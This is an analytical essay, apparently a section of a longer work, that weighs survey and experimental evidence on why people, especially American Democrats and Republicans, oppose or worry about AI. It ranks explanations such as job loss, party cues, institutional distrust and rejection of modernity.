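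Few workers expect to lose their own jobs to AI. In Gallup surveys of US workers aged 25 to 65, 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years (Bloom and Makridis 2026, *The Politics of AI*). That gap could be due to chance, so fear for one's own job can't explain why Democrats worry more about AI.

The gap between 71 percent and about 14 percent is partly due to the different time spans. It may also mean that people worry more about the country or their children than about themselves. Some do fear for their own work. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night, and said there was nothing he could do to control it.

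### Distrust of government and companies

People can oppose AI because they distrust the companies that build it, or the government that is supposed to regulate them, without objecting to modern life in general. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares this distrust by party in 2024 and in February 2026. The table shows the percentage of US adults who had not too much confidence, or none.

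| Confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

While Joe Biden was president, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust the government's ability to regulate AI. Under Trump, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to distrust it. Distrust of AI companies also fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, even though elections don't change who runs them. These changes canceled out, leaving overall distrust of the companies at 59 percent in both years. Much of this distrust therefore seems to depend on who is in power and who their allies are.

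Flanders and Nungsari cite a 2023 study in which the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway found that people who trusted others more had more positive attitudes to AI, while people who distrusted corporations had more negative ones. Schepman and Rodway used a questionnaire they had developed, which scores positive and negative attitudes separately because many people have both. They surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether people's trust or their attitudes to AI came first.

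In their own analysis, Flanders and Nungsari found that people with more trust in others or more confidence in business tended to view AI favorably. But once they accounted for other answers, people with more confidence in government sometimes viewed AI less favorably. They suggest that people who distrust officials because they think them incompetent may fear what those officials will do with AI, while people who think officials are corrupt may welcome a machine that replaces them.

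### An experiment on rules and who sets them

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to testing what would satisfy an objector. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features were combined at random, any difference in how often people chose proposals with a given feature is an effect of that feature.

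Participants chose safety-first proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. The gap between government and company control was only about a quarter as large, and it disappeared for AI in the workplace. Participants seem to have cared much more about what the rules were for than about who ran them, which counts against the view that distrust of the companies is the main cause of opposition. The results don't support the anti-modernity reading either, since participants rated even the innovation-first proposals above the midpoint of the scale.

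Lundgren and Tallberg also found that support for regulating AI had no significant relation to left-right ideology, occupation, trust in government or trust in technology firms. Support was higher among people who thought AI was risky, and among those who were older, richer, better educated or more knowledgeable about AI. If support for regulation came from a rejection of modern knowledge, it should have been lower among people who were better educated or knew more about AI.

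The link with perceived risk explains less than it appears to, because thinking AI is dangerous and wanting safety rules for it are nearly the same opinion. The experiment also measured support for rules rather than opposition to AI.

Politics did matter in an earlier German study. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over in June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from some answers to others that depend on them. The network breaks the probability of any full set of answers into smaller pieces:

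P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = ∏ P(*X*ᵢ | parents of *X*ᵢ)

Each *X* is one answer, and its "parents" are the answers with arrows pointing to it. Once the parents are known, answers further back along the arrows don't improve the prediction. A computer searched for the network that best balanced fit and simplicity, then repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to find the arrows that kept appearing.

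Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate and whether they intended to vote for the left or the right. The arrows in the network don't by themselves show what causes what, because the researchers set some of their directions in advance. They didn't allow any arrow to run from opinions about AI to politics, so the network could never have shown opinions about AI changing somebody's vote. Unsurprisingly, people who think the EU's rules are too weak also tend to want legal requirements.

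The German study measured politics by voting intention and offered only "yes" or "no" answers on regulation, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg used left-right ideology and a seven-point scale. That may explain why the two studies' findings on politics differ. Opinion may also have changed in the two and a half years between them.

### Party cues

Republicans warmed to AI and Democrats cooled on it as Trump embraced the industry, which is what would happen if Americans took their view of AI from their party's leaders. The swing in distrust of government and companies is also consistent with this explanation. The change may have begun before Trump took office. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured American opinion every day, found that Republican support for developing AI rose and overtook Democratic support around the November 2024 election. It suggests three possible causes: Republicans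 liked the commercial growth of AI, Democrats disliked its association with Elon Musk, or people see more to gain from a technology when their own party is about to run the country.

*How new issues become polarized* combined a survey of legislators with case studies and found early, broad support for AI policy in both parties, even for types of regulation that usually divide them. Neither party had an established position yet and the lobbying coalitions had not formed, so legislators had no cues to follow. By contrast, PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that voters' views on AI policy are now lining up with their party preferences.

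In an American experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it over three rounds. Some participants first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party, and ChatGPT persuaded them 28 percent less than it persuaded those who had read a neutral message. Partisan cues can therefore change how people respond to AI, though being hard to persuade is different from opposing the technology.

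*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) had participants read about deceptive AI use by a political party, varied which party it was, and measured whether they wanted powerful AI systems "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In a group of 1,477 participants who rated the Republican Party far above the Democratic Party, 41 percent wanted this. That is a lot of support for a drastic measure, and it came before Trump's second administration adopted AI as a cause.

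In experiments on trade policy, political scientists have found that people turn against an agreement when the other party supports it, but that their own party's support has little effect on their views. If opinion on AI followed the same pattern, Democrats' views would have changed more than Republicans'. Democrats' trust in government did change more, by 20 points compared with 9 for Republicans, but their trust in companies changed by 6 points, compared with 7 for Republicans.

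Cues from party leaders can't explain all opposition to AI. Most of the national rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, before either party had a clear position on AI. Trump has opposed a slowdown, yet 54 percent of Republicans said in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies and hold them liable for harm. The voters surveyed also agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute sides with Hawley on AI regulation, and the statements differed in content as well as author. Still, voters who simply copied the president would be unlikely to give these answers.

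Party cues therefore explain the *gap* between Republicans and Democrats much better than they explain why so many people in both parties are worried.

### Warnings, social media and AI that nobody asked for

AI executives have said for years that their products could destroy jobs or even humanity. If people believed them, opposition should rise after a prominent warning. The big rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 is consistent with this, because several heads of AI companies signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023. But ChatGPT had been released only months earlier, and no survey can separate its effect from the statement's.

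The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 are a cleaner test. In February, 63 percent of US adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In late September, after the industry's leaders had asked for a slowdown, 64 percent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The comparison is rough because Pew also let people say they weren't sure, which 16 percent did, but it shows no sign of a jump. Navigator Research found that AI's favorability dipped in September, though it recovered within weeks.

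Disappointment with social media is a popular explanation for opposition to AI, and it applies to both parties. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019. People who disliked how Facebook handled their data might well expect worse from AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 71 percent of US adults think AI will make their personal information less secure, while only 3 percent think it will make it more secure.

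In 2021, well after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, adults under 30 were the age group most excited about AI. If experience with social media drives suspicion of AI, they should have been suspicious from the start, because they grew up with social media. A better test would be to ask the same people what social media has done to them and what they think of AI.

Many people also feel that companies have imposed AI on them. Sixty percent of US adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10 percent aren't sure whether they do. Only 49 percent use chatbots, which people have to seek out. If the lack of choice causes the resentment, people should think better of AI they have chosen, and they seem to. Thirty percent of adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, say that chatbots make them more productive, and only 5 percent of adults say the opposite. But 40 percent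 of adults expect AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and only 16 percent expect it to be positive.

But people are often more cheerful about their own lives than about the country, and this gap could be another example. People may also have chosen to use chatbots because they already liked AI. An experiment could settle this by giving some workers a choice about using an AI tool and requiring others to use it.

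### Anti-establishment feeling

Some odd agreements about AI, such as the one between Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, make more sense if politics has two separate divisions, one between left and right and the other between ordinary people and those in charge. In *American Politics in Two Dimensions*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues looked for the second division in two national surveys, one of 2,000 US adults in 2019 and another in 2020. They asked how far people agreed with statements expressing three attitudes: that secret plots explain events, that elites have betrayed the people, and that politics is a battle between good and evil.

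These attitudes clustered together, and people's scores had little to do with their party or ideology. High scorers were more likely to support Trump and Sanders, but not Joe Biden, and more likely to accept political violence. Uscinski and colleagues also propose that politicians can draw anti-establishment voters to their own side, as Trump did in 2016, which leads people to mistake these voters for extreme conservatives. Their surveys support this claim less directly, because observing such a shift would take years of data.

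This describes well how left and right could reach the same level of opposition to AI without sharing an ideology. But it was not a study of AI, so evidence for the connection has to come from elsewhere. In a sample of about 300 people, psychologists found that those prone to conspiracy beliefs had more negative attitudes to AI, which is weak evidence for explaining the views of a country. Worry about AI is also so common that it seems unlikely to come mainly from people who see politics as a battle between good and evil.

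Blue Rose Research (2026) asked a milder question in an online survey of 6,265 Americans in December 2025. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that things in America "are rigged for the elite" over one that things are mostly fair and hard work is rewarded. That included 88 percent of Harris voters and 41 percent of Trump voters. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the wider survey on AI a Democratic Party messaging document, because the survey's last slide identifies which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". Many technology companies fund ITIF, a think tank, but the criticism is reasonable. The "rigged" statement also mentions big corporations and the wealthy, which would attract people on the left. Even so, the 47-point gap suggests that anti-establishment feeling depends more on party than it did in Uscinski's surveys, at least when one party controls the government.

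According to C-SPAM's *Leading political scientist offers new perspective on a divided America* (2026), Uscinski told an audience at Ohio State University in April that anti-establishment feeling was rising. But the feeling isn't new. His paper cites American farmers in the 1950s who were ready to vote out whoever held office, though they did not oppose tractors.

### Pessimism about science and objections to modern life

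If opposition to AI is a rejection of modernity, people's views of AI should follow their views of science, industry and individual freedom more closely than anything else. Flanders and Nungsari found some evidence consistent with this. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favorable view of AI, ahead of religion, income, education and trust in institutions.

The researchers' model did modestly better than guessing. Given a random person who thought AI was good and another who thought it was bad, it scored the first higher 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the question about science and technology, the figure fell only to 75 percent, partly because the other answers contain some of the same information. The data were provisional and the analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers chose some of their methods as they went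 along.

The study also had only one question about AI. It could show that pessimism about science predicts opinions of AI better than general values and trust do, but not whether it predicts them better than fear of what AI will do to jobs does. The fifth premise depends on that second comparison.

People can also be pessimistic about science without rejecting modernity. Someone may say that technology is making the world worse because of nuclear weapons, carbon emissions or social media, and want governments to fix those problems. In the group of mostly rich and secular societies that includes the United States, people with more secular values were more favorable to AI, as we would expect if opposition to AI were a rejection of modernity. But people who scored high on personal autonomy, democratic voice and political participation, which are clearly modern values, were slightly less favorable.

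*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) tested the influence of cultural values more directly. According to Flanders and Nungsari's summary, it found that individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and skepticism about technology all shape attitudes to AI. Only skepticism about technology is close to what Smith describes, and egalitarians have long objected to how industrial wealth is distributed.

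Some people object to modern life as a whole on moral and religious grounds, as Kingsnorth's book shows, but there is little evidence of this in surveys. In Flanders and Nungsari's study, differences between value groups, some of them strongly religious, explained almost none of the variation in opinion of AI.

### People who worry about AI but use it

Workers' use of AI is hard to reconcile with the view that opposition to it is a retreat from the modern world. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats, the more worried party, use AI more than Republicans do. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8 percent of Democratic workers used it at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5 percent of Republican workers. Both figures had more than doubled since the spring of 2024.

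Education accounts for most of the difference, since 57 percent of the Democrats in the sample had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of the Republicans. The table shows how the gap in the share who used AI at least weekly, for 2024 and 2025 combined, changes as the analysis controls for more differences between workers.

| What the comparison allows for | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
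|---|---|
| Survey date only | +4.8 |
| Education as well | +0.8 |
| Education, other personal traits, occupation and industry | −2.1 |

A gap of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, but the last figure is statistically significant. Among people with similar backgrounds and jobs, Democrats use AI slightly less, and their attitudes may reduce their use a little. This effect is very small, which does not fit well with the claim that they are rejecting modernity.

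Labow reports that in September 2026 similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote technological innovation. Fortune puts the national figures at about 80 percent for both human control and protecting workers, and about half for innovation. Democrats placed more importance than Republicans on the environment and less on competition with other countries.

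Of the same respondents, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, so at least 14 percent of Americans must think so and also want the government to make innovation a high priority. If the two opinions were unrelated, the figure would be about 32 percent. The half of the public that didn't call innovation a high priority doesn't necessarily oppose it, since that half presumably includes people who answered "somewhat important". But people can also tell a pollster that innovation is important without having to give anything up for it.

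### The best reply

Defenders of the anti-modernity reading can answer that people often use what they resent. A worker whose employer has adopted AI may have no real choice about using it, and Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to work for such employers. Kaczynski made this argument about cars, which people came to need whether they liked them or not. Use doesn't prove approval, but a quarter of US adults use chatbots for fun, and nearly as many use them to make or edit images, very likely by choice.

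Their stronger argument is that distrust of institutions is itself a turn against modernity. Giddens held that modern life depends on trusting systems run by experts we never meet, such as the engineers who keep planes in the air. A society that lost this trust would be abandoning something more basic than a technology. Some evidence supports them. Flanders and Nungsari found that people who were less willing to let experts make decisions were also less favorable to AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of Americans said they trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent preferred the Republicans.

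This kind of distrust, however, shifts from one party's supporters to the other's when a new president takes office, which we would not expect if it were a rejection of modern institutions. Two-thirds of Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, but about eight in ten think it important that the government keep AI under human control, so many seem to want the same institutions to work better. Modern constitutions also provide for courts, elections and a free press on the assumption that citizens should distrust power. The argument that distrust is a rejection of modernity applies best to people who distrust every expert under every government, and neither the polls nor Uscinski's surveys suggest that they make up most of AI's critics.

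### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the explanations by the overall strength of the evidence for each. An explanation can rank high because it correlates with opposition to AI, even if there is little evidence that it causes that opposition.

| Explanation | Evidence that it goes with opposition | Evidence that it causes opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Particular harms, including job losses | Strong: perceived risk predicts support for safety rules | Moderate: people choose safety over innovation in an experiment, and worry rose most in the age groups that came to expect job losses |
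| Party cues | Strong for the gap between parties, weak for the overall level | Moderate: the timing fits, and experiments show related effects |
| Distrust of companies and government | Moderate, but it changes with the president | Weak |
| Pessimism about science and technology | Moderate: the best predictor among general values | None yet |
| Anti-establishment feeling | Indirect | None yet |
| The industry's own warnings | Mixed | Weak: the timing fits in 2023 but not clearly in 2026 |
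| AI imposed without consent | Plausible | None yet |
| Disappointment with social media | Plausible, though the timing is doubtful | None yet |
| Moral or religious objection to modern life | Weak, except among a small minority | None yet |

The top two places in the ranking are the most certain. Researchers have also shown by experiment that describing AI's environmental effects negatively raises support for regulating AI, while describing them positively lowers that support. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. This suggests that what people hear about harm can change their minds.

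The order lower down is much less certain, because some explanations rank low for lack of experiments, not because experiments failed to support them. Several explanations also overlap. An executive's warning may make a worker fear for their job, and a party leader can tell supporters which companies to distrust. Pessimism about science could be a cause or a result of all these attitudes.

A registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, may help explain the overlap. Between August and November 2026, it asked some participants to think about their economic identity before dividing $100 among organizations that deal with different effects of AI. If this changes how they divide the money, it would suggest that the harms a person worries about can depend on which part of their identity they have in mind.

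Flanders and Nungsari propose an experiment that would test the fifth premise more directly. All participants would read about an AI system with the same abilities, but the researchers would vary who deployed it, who owned it, who benefited and how closely humans supervised it. If opponents changed their minds when the owner or the supervision changed, that would suggest they had been objecting to those things. If most of them still objected to a well-supervised system that their own community owned and profited from, Smith's explanation would look much stronger.
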